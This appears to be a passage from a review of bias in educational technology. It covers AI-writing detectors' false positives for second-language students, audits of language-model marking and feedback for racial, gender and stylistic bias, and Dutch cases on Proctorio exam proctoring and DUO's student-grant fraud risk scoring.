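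The best independent evidence on commercial detectors comes from real applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 on essays from 2020 to 2022, when almost no applicant could have used AI. Each applicant had submitted about five essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants and Pangram from 0.3%, with no sign of a higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But these applicants were graduates applying to a competitive programme, and their English was probably better than that of many first-year students. The GPTZero figure also includes only results that the software marked as high-confidence. When the researchers added less confident results and essays labelled as mixed human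 and AI writing, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

The table shows these results alongside the detector makers' own tests. GPTZero published the last three rows in November 2026, using the figures its competitors had reported for theirs.

| Detector | Texts | Second-language writers flagged | Comparison group flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, 2023 | 91 TOEFL and 88 US school essays | 61% | 5% | Liang and colleagues |
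| Plagramme, 2025 | The same essays | 23% | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| GPTZero 3.9 | Applications from 2020–22 | 0.8% of all applicants, no gap found | | Isley and colleagues |
| Pangram 3.1 | Applications from 2020–22 | 0.3% of all applicants, no gap found | | Isley and colleagues |
| Turnitin, 2023 | Learner and native essays, 300+ words | 1.4% | 1.3% | The maker |
| Pangram, 2026 | Learner and native essays, 300+ words | 0.02% | 0.00% | The maker |
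| GPTZero 5.0 | Learner and native essays, 300+ words | 0% | 0% | The maker |

GPTZero also reports no false positives on Liang's 91 TOEFL essays or on 914 essays by English learners in American schools. The TOEFL essays have been public since 2023, so a developer has had years to make its detector classify them correctly. Even zero false positives in 914 essays is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.3%. The minimum length also matters, because Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, and plenty of homework is shorter than that.

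Liang's 61% figure no longer describes the best detectors. On essay-length work that students wrote unaided, GPTZero and Pangram now produce few false positives, and independent researchers have not found a gap between native and non-native writers. This is not true of every product. Plagramme still flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores barely correlated with how predictable the text was, so something else must explain the gap. None of the independent studies in this section tested Turnitin. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, still reports median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. These rates are similar to Liang's, and a university that relies on them should check which detectors and versions they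 describe.

A detector with few false positives can also miss a lot of AI-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but classified 27% to 45% of AI-rewritten ones as fully human, depending on the field.

Second-language students may now be more at risk of being flagged for using AI to improve their English than for text they wrote alone. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged, and had a language model improve the prose. Pangram then flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The model was free to rewrite whole sentences, so pure grammar correction might set off fewer flags. But if a course allows AI for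 polishing language and not for producing ideas, a detector cannot tell the two uses apart. The students who most need the permitted help will be flagged most often, even if the detector never misjudges text that a student wrote alone.

### How often a flag is wrong

Even a modest gap in false positive rates has a large effect on how likely a flag is to be correct. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, second-language students submit 100. A tenth of each group's essays are AI-written, and the detector catches 80% of those. It also wrongly flags 10% of the essays that second-language students wrote themselves, compared with 1% for other students. About 53% of the flags on second-language students' essays would then be wrong, compared with about 10% for other students.

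| | Second-language essays | Other essays |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 900 |
| AI-written | 10 | 90 |
| AI-written and flagged | 8 | 72 |
| Student's own work | 90 | 810 |
| Student's own work but flagged | 9 | 8 |
| Share of flagged writers who are innocent | 9 of 17 (53%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

If a hearing treated every flag as proof, it would convict more innocent than guilty second-language students, while nine in ten convictions of other students would be correct. Both groups cheat equally often, so different rates of cheating don't explain the gap. The overall figures hide the gap because the detector flags only 17 of the 900 honest essays, and its maker could truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 2%.

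The strength of a flag can be measured by dividing the detection rate by the false positive rate. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 80 for most students (80% ÷ 1%) but only by 8 for second-language students (80% ÷ 10%). The odds beforehand were 1 to 9 in both groups, so a flag raises them to only 8 to 9 for a second-language student, who is still slightly more likely to be innocent than not. With the 61% false positive rate of 2023, about 55 of 63 flagged second-language writers would be innocent. With a 1% rate for everyone, about one in ten flagged students in each group would be innocent.

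However, equal rates do not protect students from being wrongly flagged when cheating is rare. If only 1% of the 900 other essays were AI-written, the detector would correctly flag about 7 essays and wrongly flag about 9.

### Students who contested a result

In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published summaries of four complaints about alleged AI misconduct. Three involved international or second-language students (Aformeziem, 2026, *Catching the wrong students*). One of these students, whose work Turnitin had flagged, told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google as a second-language writer. The panel took this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman partly upheld the complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less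 reliable for non-native speakers. In another case, a student had used the writing assistant Grammarly, believing that the rules allowed it for second-language writers. The ombudsman found that the student had no fair opportunity to respond, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

American courts have been less receptive so far. Thierry Rignol, a French-born executive MBA student at Yale, sued after the university suspended him for a year over a 2024 exam. A teaching assistant had suspected him of using AI, and staff ran his answers through the detector GPTZero. Rignol alleges that Yale discriminated against him as a non-native speaker, pressured him to confess, and used a type of detector that its own policies rule out. Yale says he ignored requests for the original document file, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge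 Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*. In May 2025 Judge Sarah Russell denied him a preliminary injunction, which would have protected him during the case. That November she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's motion to dismiss, according to Steele's *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* (2025). The suit was still under way in July 2026, according to a lawyer's note, Sever's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong*.

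The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a Chinese doctoral student, after a GPTZero result and his examiners' own suspicions. A federal court dismissed his suit in October 2025 without barring a new one, and the state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). In both American cases the university had evidence or suspicions besides the score, so the cases are poor tests of an example in 2024 federal guidance, in which a teacher fails two English learners because of a detector's result.

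### Whether to switch detectors off

Some universities have stopped relying on detectors. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* lists Vanderbilt, Waterloo, Michigan State and Yale among those that have switched them off or played them down. Chopra (2026) reported in October that American universities were turning away from them, in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*.

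Teachers still suspect students when the software is switched off, and their unaided judgement is often worse than the software's. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays. When the officers thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero also classified it that way about two-thirds of the time. Stowe and colleagues' expert annotators did no better than chance, though they showed no significant bias against language learners. Practice may help a great deal. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 experiment in which five people who used language models daily made one error between them on 300 articles, but few departments have markers with that much experience.

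The law firm Steptoe, in *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. Karr and colleagues would weigh it alongside drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the student's own explanation. If a flag leaves the odds at about even, a saved series of drafts should settle the matter in the student's favour. Oral examinations are a less neutral check, because they test a second-language student's spoken English along with their knowledge of the essay. In the Grammarly case, the ombudsman criticised the university for relying too heavily on an oral examination.

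## Language models that mark work and write feedback

Teachers also use language models to mark students' work and draft comments on it. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) cites an American survey in which one in four teachers had used generative AI to assess student work. A student who gets a biased comment on an essay will probably never know, because nobody shows them what the same essay would have received under another name, whereas a biased AI-writing detector can at least lead to a hearing where the student can respond.

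### Two ways to audit a marker

Researchers make that comparison in two ways. The first is to keep the work fixed and change only the student's name or description. If the same essays get different comments when the prompt describes the writer as Black instead of White, the description must be the cause. This is strong evidence of different treatment, provided the researchers use enough essays or repeated runs, since a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

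However, this kind of audit measures how a model responds to a description of the student, but not how often models receive one. Few teachers type a student's race into a marking tool. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) reply in *Marked Pedagogies* that schools may connect feedback tools to systems that hold student records, and that models can infer some traits from names and writing. Because the essay stays the same, the audit also misses any bias in how models respond to differences in students' writing.

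In the second kind of audit, researchers rewrite the same content in another style, such as slang or the phrasing of a second-language writer, without stating the writer's identity. This is closer to ordinary marking, where the marker has only the text, and it can point to a disparate impact if some groups use the penalised style more than others. Keeping the content the same is difficult because, although a correct equation stays correct in slang, an argument may lose precision and deserve a lower mark. The rewritten answers are also imitations, so a penalty for them does not show how many marks real students lose.

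Neither design covers what a teacher does with the model's output, or whether the student learns less because of it.

### The same essay with a different student

Tan and colleagues used the first design on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B) wrote comments, without marks, to help the student revise. They first received no description of the student, and then a one-line description of the student's race, sex, achievement, motivation or learning needs.

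When the prompt described the student as Black, the comments contained more praise and more references to personal experience, and fewer words such as "evidence", "claim" and "unclear". One comment suggested writing about how community service empowers "young Black leaders". For Hispanic students, more of the feedback was about correct English, much as it was for English learners. Girls got more affectionate comments, while boys got more about evidence and reasoning.

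To measure these shifts, the team listed the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each description. They then calculated the share of words in the comments that came from that list, leaving out common words and words specific to the essay topic.

| Description of the student | Share with no description | Increase with the description |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 3.8 points |
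| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 points |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 points |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 points |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 points |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 points |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 points |
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | 2.4 points |

The team chose the words from the same comments in which it then counted them, so some increase was inevitable and its size is more informative. Describing a student as Black nearly tripled the share of words from that list, though only to about three in every hundred. The word lists for race and sex also depended heavily on the essay topic. Lists for the two topics overlapped by 24% to 38%, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs, achievement and motivation.

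The stated descriptions had larger and more consistent effects than names alone, and their effects were often about ten times as large as those of the real writers' own characteristics. A school that keeps descriptions out of its prompts should therefore see much less of this bias. The bias can look like kindness, because a student who gets more praise and less criticism may be pleased with the comments, but that student has less guidance for revising. Tan and colleagues did not test whether students' revisions suffered.

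Hardy (2026) uses a single example in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* to illustrate how easily bias can appear. On 1 May 2024, Hardy gave ChatGPT one third-grader's story about astronauts and asked for a score from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and similar conventions. The story scored 1 when the writer was described as White and 0 when the writer was described as Black. Hardy ran each version once, so the difference could be ordinary variation between runs, and the example does not show how often models mark Black students down.

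The same paper contains a larger test of Khanmigo, an AI assistant from the education non-profit Khan Academy. In July 2024 Hardy had it draft special-education plans, which are legally binding in the United States, for a third-grader who was struggling in maths and good at sports. Hardy varied only the student's stated race and analysed 69 of the plans. Small-group or one-to-one teaching appeared in 81% of the plans for White students, 43% of those for Hispanic students and 28% of those for Black students. Timers to keep the student on task appeared in 48% of the plans for Black students and 10% of those for White students.

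These are large gaps in the help a child would receive, but the set-up was artificial. Hardy entered the student's race in the box meant for a disability, and produced different plans by adding blank spaces to the prompt. So the 69 plans are variations on three requests, not plans for 69 children.

### Behaviour plans and students' names

In August 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for young people, published an assessment of four AI teacher assistants. Its testers asked two of them, Google's Gemini and MagicSchool, for plans to manage a student's behaviour. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), they ran the same prompt, about an aggressive student who struggled with reading, 50 times with names common among White Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans.

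The plans for students with Black-coded names were more punitive overall. For Annie, Gemini recommended calm, "non-escalating" responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression, and for Kareem it suggested only clear expectations and replacement behaviours. Robbie Torney, who runs the organisation's AI programmes, told Education Week that individual plans for the Black-coded names had looked pretty good. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that the pattern appeared only when the testers compared the whole sets. A teacher who asks for a plan for a single child could not notice it.

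Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the result, but Google switched off the shortcut that offered teachers behaviour plans while it did more testing. MagicSchool pointed out that it tells teachers not to enter students' names. Chalkbeat's account gives examples of the plans but no counts, and the companies' statements in it include no test results, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Teachers lose nothing by leaving names out, since a name doesn't help explain why a child is aggressive. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* goes further and advises against using these tools for behaviour plans or special-education plans.

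### The same answer in a different style

Leaving out a student's name does not help if the model reacts to how the student writes. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10, giving 480 grades in total. The table shows how many points the rewritten essays lost on average, with the effect size (Cohen's d) in brackets.

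| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

Here the effect size is the average penalty divided by how much the penalty varied between essays. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The 4.25 means Llama took nearly two points off almost every informal essay.

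Programming answers lost almost no marks. In mathematics, the only statistically significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing (effect size 0.59). Across the twelve tests outside essay writing, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five. Both models gave most of the maths answers nearly full marks, so lenient marking may explain part of the apparent fairness.

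Every grading prompt told the model not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language, but the penalty for essays remained. The instruction may have reduced that penalty, but Jadhav and colleagues never graded the answers without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. A school has no reason to leave such an instruction out, but should not rely on it alone.

The study used only 20 original essays. The researchers wrote the answers and set the human reference scores themselves, and they report no independent check that the informal essays were as well argued as the originals. The penalties are so consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation, but some of the points may have been lost because the informal essays were weaker.

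In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma-3-27B on 480 scored essays, then tested it on a separate set of 12,100 real essays from the TOEFL English test, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. The model put 78% of the 12,100 essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the official human markers, but within each band it gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages.

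Some of that gap may reflect real differences in essay quality. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5, and the public data do not include exact human scores. Human markers put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, against 17% of Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays in the medium band were probably nearer the top of it. Gayed also describes an earlier study in which a version of GPT-3.5 was more generous than human markers to all four language groups it covered, but gave German speakers an advantage by being most generous to them.

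### Smaller gaps, no gaps and newer models

Some models seem to ignore a student's stated gender. Du and colleagues asked six models for feedback on 600 real student essays, describing the writer either as John at an all-boys school or as Emily at an all-girls school. They converted the feedback into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and measured the distance between the two versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no detectable shift. GPT-5 mini showed a small shift (an effect size of about 0.2), GPT-4o mini a medium one (0.6) and Llama-3-8B a large one (over 1.1).

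The team also ran 300 unchanged essays twice and found that random variation did not explain the shifts. A measure of overall meaning could miss a slightly warmer tone or one missing criticism, so finding no gap does not prove that the feedback was equivalent. Feedback from all six models also changed when the researchers replaced male words in the essays with female ones. That test altered the essay itself, so comments that mentioned the replaced words were bound to differ somewhat. The reverse change had almost no effect, which is harder to explain.

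Language models can also favour groups that usually face discrimination. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit of hiring decisions in which leading models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, possibly because developers had corrected for the opposite bias. Marking is a different task, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model disadvantages the same groups. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) summarises an older study in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's stated race, income and type of school.

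*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tutors on maths, physics and chemistry, with another language model playing the student. It rated the tutoring on criteria such as whether the tutor spotted mistakes and gave useful next steps. It then scored the gap between two groups of students from 0 (no consistent difference) to 1 (every difference favours the same group). The largest gaps came from stating the student's first language or immigration background. In physics, the first-language gap was 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini.

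These figures average the sizes of several gaps and ignore their direction, so even an unbiased tutor would score above zero. With the 150 physics questions used for GPT-5-mini, chance would produce a figure of roughly 0.08 or more. The 0.21 is well above that, but many of the smaller gaps in the study are not. The weakest tutor, Llama-3.1-8B, seemed the fairest when the prompt stated a characteristic outright, but it scored 0.21 in physics when the prompt gave only a name.

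The newest models in these tests are GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. GPT-5 mini's output varied less with gender than GPT-4o mini's, which suggests some improvement, but Zhao and colleagues found no sign that more capable tutors were generally fairer. A school therefore needs test results for the model version it uses and the task it uses it for.

### When adapting to a student becomes stereotyping

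Vendors sell these tools partly on how well they adapt to each student. Common Sense Media recommends telling the tools about students' learning needs, although such descriptions clearly shifted the comments in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. Tan and colleagues think some adaptation may be better than none, as long as the vendor says openly what the model is meant to do with the information.

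A teacher can test a comment by looking for the sentence in the student's work that prompted it and asking whether a classmate who wrote the same sentence would have got the same advice. If an essay contains "i think", a reminder to capitalise the "I" is useful whoever wrote it. But if the model gives that reminder when the prompt describes the writer as Hispanic and omits it when the prompt describes the same writer as White, the ethnic label produced the reminder.

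Comments that depend on race or sex nearly always fail this test. In one example from Tan and colleagues, a model suggested that an Asian student use a "cultural perspective" to argue that community service takes time from academic work. Nothing in the essay makes that a better argument for an Asian student than for anyone else. Extra grammar advice for English learners also fails when their essays are identical to other students'. An English learner with sound grammar but a weak argument needs help with the argument.

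Adapting feedback to a disability is harder, because one essay may not show that a student loses track of long instructions. The evidence then has to come from the student's support plan or a teacher who knows them. Asking the model for one suggestion at a time is safer than giving it a diagnosis and letting it guess what the student needs. This changes how the advice is presented without lowering the standard expected of the work. An unmotivated student may also benefit from a friendlier tone, but still needs to be told when a paragraph has no evidence.

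A difference in marks or feedback can be based on evidence in the work and still be unjustified. A marker who deducts points for informal language is responding to real evidence, but the teacher also has to ask whether the assignment is meant to assess formality. It can be fair to deduct marks for non-native phrasing in an English examination, but not in a physics answer whose meaning is clear. Adapting material accurately to a student's level can also hold the student back. Torney's example is a tool that gives a struggling reader easier texts all year, so that the student never practises at grade level.

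Schools sometimes want cultural adaptation. Hawai'i has required its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 22 teachers there, who wanted tools that would show whether an AI-written text reflected Native Hawaiian experience or a Western account. This cultural content comes from the curriculum and goes to the whole class, which is quite different from a model guessing a child's interests from their ancestry.

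### Compared with human markers

Teachers have many of the same biases as the models, which is unsurprising because models learn from text that people wrote. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, tend to overpraise minority students' work and avoid criticising it for fear of seeming racist. Other studies they cite link teachers' judgements to gender stereotypes and report that teachers have lower expectations of students with learning disabilities and English learners.

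It is much less clear whether teachers or models are more biased. None of the audits described above gave teachers the same essays and labels as the models, or compared how many points teachers and models deducted for slang. Gayed compared a model with trained human markers, but treated the humans' scores as correct. If the markers were harsher on some groups, a model that copied them perfectly would look fair.

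*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of research from 2022 to August 2025, found that agreement varied substantially between studies. Hardy pooled 890 results on ten short-answer questions and found that the questions human markers disagreed about were not reliably the ones models marked wrongly. On one reading question, human markers' agreement with each other was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, but GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.50. Teachers who check the model only on questions they find hard to mark themselves would miss failures like this.

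A popular model can repeat the same bias in thousands of schools, while a biased teacher affects only their own classes. But a model is easier to test, because a school can submit the same essay under 50 names in an afternoon and compare the marks. A teacher would recognise the essay the second time. Removing names helps with both teachers and models, but both still see how the essay is written, which can also prompt bias.

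Many schools will use both, with a teacher reviewing the model's marks. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because Du and colleagues cite evidence that teachers tend to pass on AI feedback with few changes, and the bias in the behaviour plans could not be seen in any single plan. A better check is for teachers to mark a sample of work without names before they see the model's marks, then compare the gaps between groups of students in the two sets of marks.

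## Dutch complaints over exam proctoring and student-grant checks

A student who suspects a system has treated her unfairly sees only her own results, so she can't run the tests that a school can. In one Dutch case, a student complained that exam software could not find her face because she is Black, and lost on that point. In another, the government admitted that its student-finance agency had discriminated against students with a migration background for about a decade, and decided to cancel their fines.

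### Robin Pocornie's exams

In 2020–21 Robin Pocornie was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, which had moved most of its exams online because of the pandemic. To prevent cheating, VU used Proctorio, a program that monitors students through their webcams. Before showing the exam questions, Proctorio ran several checks, one of which used a face-detection algorithm to test whether anyone was in front of the camera. Pocornie's complaint concerned face detection, which only finds a face in an image, although some press reports called it face recognition, the term for identifying whose face it is.

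Pocornie regularly got the messages "face not found" and "room too dark". The program also shut her out several times during an exam, and she had to log in again. According to DutchNews.nl's *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate against black student* (2023), the software worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face, which she said her white fellow students did not have to do. Extra light helps a camera find anyone in a dim room, so the lamp doesn't prove her case. But lighting and skin colour could both have played a part. If the software needs more light to detect a darker face, it could fail for her in a room where it would work for a white student.

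VU replied that other students had login problems too, and that these were unrelated to skin colour. In July 2022 Pocornie took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, as NL Times reported in *Webcam exam software "discriminatory," doesn't recognize darker skin tones, says student* (2022). The Institute judges discrimination complaints, but its decisions are not binding and it cannot impose fines or award damages. The Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch organisation, supported her.

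### How the burden of proof shifted

Normally the person who makes an accusation has to prove it, but European equality law relaxes this rule for discrimination. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch article on employment law, sets out the steps. The complainant first presents facts that suggest discrimination. If these facts create a presumption of discrimination, the other side has to show that there was none. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2011 and 2012 that equality law gives the complainant no right to inspect the other side's data. However, a refusal to disclose the data can count towards the presumption.

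The Institute found such a presumption in an interim ruling on 9 December 2022. It explained its reasoning in an announcement that appears in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Pocornie had no effective way to examine how the software worked, and the Court of Justice allows a person in that position to rely on more general data. She could therefore cite academic research showing that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. She and VU also agreed that the software had hampered her several times. The Institute said this was the first time anyone had succeeded in making algorithmic discrimination plausible.

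The research established a risk, but it could not show how often Proctorio failed in VU's exams. Proctorio had commissioned an outside test of its software, which reportedly found no sign of discrimination, but the results were not public and the Institute could not check them. VU argued from its login records that Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble. The Institute considered these records incomplete because they did not adequately compare her with other students. VU had not supplied the other students' average login time, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

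According to the employment-law article, Dutch lawyers generally agree that the accused party needs only enough evidence to cast serious doubt on a presumption of discrimination to defeat it, so VU did not have to prove that Proctorio worked equally well for everyone.

### What the login data could prove

VU responded with a statistical report by one of its own professors. On 17 October 2023 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that her skin colour had not caused the problems she did have. She had taken longer to pass the checks in one exam and had needed a restart, but the Institute attributed this to other causes, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses". It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations (Times Higher Education, *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*,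 2023).

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, had examined the professor's report on Pocornie's behalf and argued that it did not show the software was free of discrimination. In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the group also regretted that the Institute had considered only her case instead of investigating how the software performed in general.

That second criticism has a good statistical basis, because one student's record can show what went wrong for her but is a poor test of the software. Suppose the software fails to find a face in 10% of logins by light-skinned students and 20% of logins by dark-skinned students. A dark-skinned student who logs in eight times has about a 50% chance of having at most one failure. Her record will then look normal, even though the software is twice as likely to fail for her. If 200 dark-skinned students each log in once,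 the software will produce about 40 failures, where a 10% rate would produce about 20. A difference that large is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Comparing groups requires data on skin colour, and European data-protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity. But a university does not need this data for all its students. It could ask volunteers with a range of skin tones to log in repeatedly on the same laptop, in bright and dim light, and count the failed logins. This would also separate the effect of skin colour from the effects of glasses and bad internet connections, which is hard to do with login records from students' homes.

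VU did not have the software tested for discrimination before using it. According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the Institute did not hold this against the university because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it. A university buying such software today could hardly make the same excuse, particularly as the European Union's AI Act now lists exam monitoring as high-risk.

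### The ruling on the complaint procedure

Pocornie did win on another point, because VU had waited seven months before dealing with her complaint. Ad Valvas, VU's independent news outlet, reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, and Pocornie understood the ruling the same way. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), says only that the university had not handled the complaint carefully enough. The two accounts are compatible if careless handling of a complaint about racism itself counts as discrimination.

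VU apologised, promised to review its complaint procedures and said it would reconsider whether it could hold remote exams responsibly. Proctorio then ended its contract with VU. Its chief executive, Olsen, wrote in *Our Commitment to Our Principles* that the reason was the university's poor handling of the complaint, the only finding that did not concern the software.

The Institute's rulings are not binding, but they often have an effect. In September 2025 the Dutch government told the senate that over three quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures (Eerste Kamer, 2025). This does little to help complainants who can't get such a finding.

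### How DUO chose whom to visit

The Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it while still living at home, so DUO sends inspectors to check. Until June 2023, it used a points system to help choose whom to visit. An official summary on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, describes the system as a rule-based algorithm without self-learning or artificial intelligence.

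The education minister described the four-step process to parliament in *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2024). DUO first gave every recipient risk points based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and used the points to sort recipients into six risk categories. Staff then went through the list and decided who needed a visit. An outside firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours. Finally, DUO read the firm's report and, if it concluded that the student did not live at the address, reclaimed the money and sometimes added a fine.

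The risk score ran from 0 to 180. Students scored higher if they were younger or lived closer to their parents, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that vocational students scored higher than students at universities of applied sciences, who scored higher than those at research universities.

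None of these criteria mentions ethnicity. Journalists published the first evidence of a problem in June 2023, when they reported that DUO's checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, a report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, cites lawyers who said that 367 of the 376 students they had assisted had such a background. This is weak evidence about the algorithm, because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO visited.

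The minister stopped the selection at once and switched to random checks. The accountancy firm PwC then found it likely that DUO had made more checks than the risk scores implied in neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background. In March 2024 the government concluded from this that it had indirectly discriminated. No one had yet counted how many of the selected students had a migration background. Estimates had relied on surnames and impressions, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*.

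### What the national statistics showed

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, holds data on where people and their parents were born. In May 2024 it supplied totals for more than 300,000 grant recipients at different stages of DUO's process. The totals covered only groups of more than ten people and could not identify individuals, which largely avoids the privacy obstacle that Baker and colleagues describe. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin. The table shows its results for 2014, when there were about 249,000 recipients.

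| Stage of the process | How many times as likely as students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Labelled high risk by the algorithm | 2.0 |
| Picked by staff for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Picked by staff, among students labelled high risk | 5.5 |
| Picked by staff, among students labelled low risk | 1.8 |
| Visited without DUO finding misuse | 3.0 |

The algorithm doubled the chance of a high-risk label mainly because two of its criteria were proxies for a non-European background. Students with that background were more often in the lowest levels of vocational education and more often lived near their parents. According to the employment-law article, the Institute's predecessor, a Dutch commission that judged discrimination complaints, treated a factor of 1.5 as a significant disadvantage, so the algorithm alone would have exceeded that threshold.

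But most of the disparity arose after the algorithm had run. Human review, which organisations often offer as a safeguard against biased software, widened the gap from twofold to sixfold, so an audit of the software alone would have missed most of it. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. DUO's instructions to staff may explain part of the gap. For instance, they excluded student houses from visits, which would shift visits towards other groups if students of Dutch origin were more likely to live in such houses. Staff also considered whether a student lived with relatives, and they considered distance from the parents again although the algorithm had already counted it.

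The statistics neither confirm nor rule out that DUO visited these students more often because they broke the rules more often. If the last ratio in the table refers to all recipients, as its wording suggests, the group received about six times as many visits in proportion to its size but only three times as many that found no misuse. Visits to this group would then have been more likely to uncover misuse. However, staff had chosen the addresses using other clues, and the inspections may have been biased. The random sample, which could have avoided these problems, was too small to compare misuse between groups.

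Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, but the law also required DUO's criteria to be an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it, and DUO had never properly evaluated them. Researchers tested the criteria on random samples from 2014 and 2017 and found that neither age nor education predicted misuse well enough to justify using it. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. Algorithm Audit's first report had called the profile effective. That could be true of the profile as a whole even if two of its three criteria added almost nothing.

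### Apology and repayment

The minister wrote to about 5,000 students to apologise and repeated the apology in the Tweede Kamer on behalf of the whole cabinet. The government had a further reason to act after 29 October 2024, when a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because it had selected the student through a discriminatory process. DUO could not support its decision without the report of the home visit, so the court annulled the decision.

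Two weeks later the next minister, Eppo Bruins, announced that DUO would reverse every fine and reclaimed grant that had resulted from the old selection process between 2012 and June 2023. He expected this to cover 10,000 students. The repayments would cost just over €47 million, or about €4,700 per student, and the government set aside another €14 million to carry them out. Students did not have to apply, which made a large difference because only about 80 cases were still open and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen closed ones.

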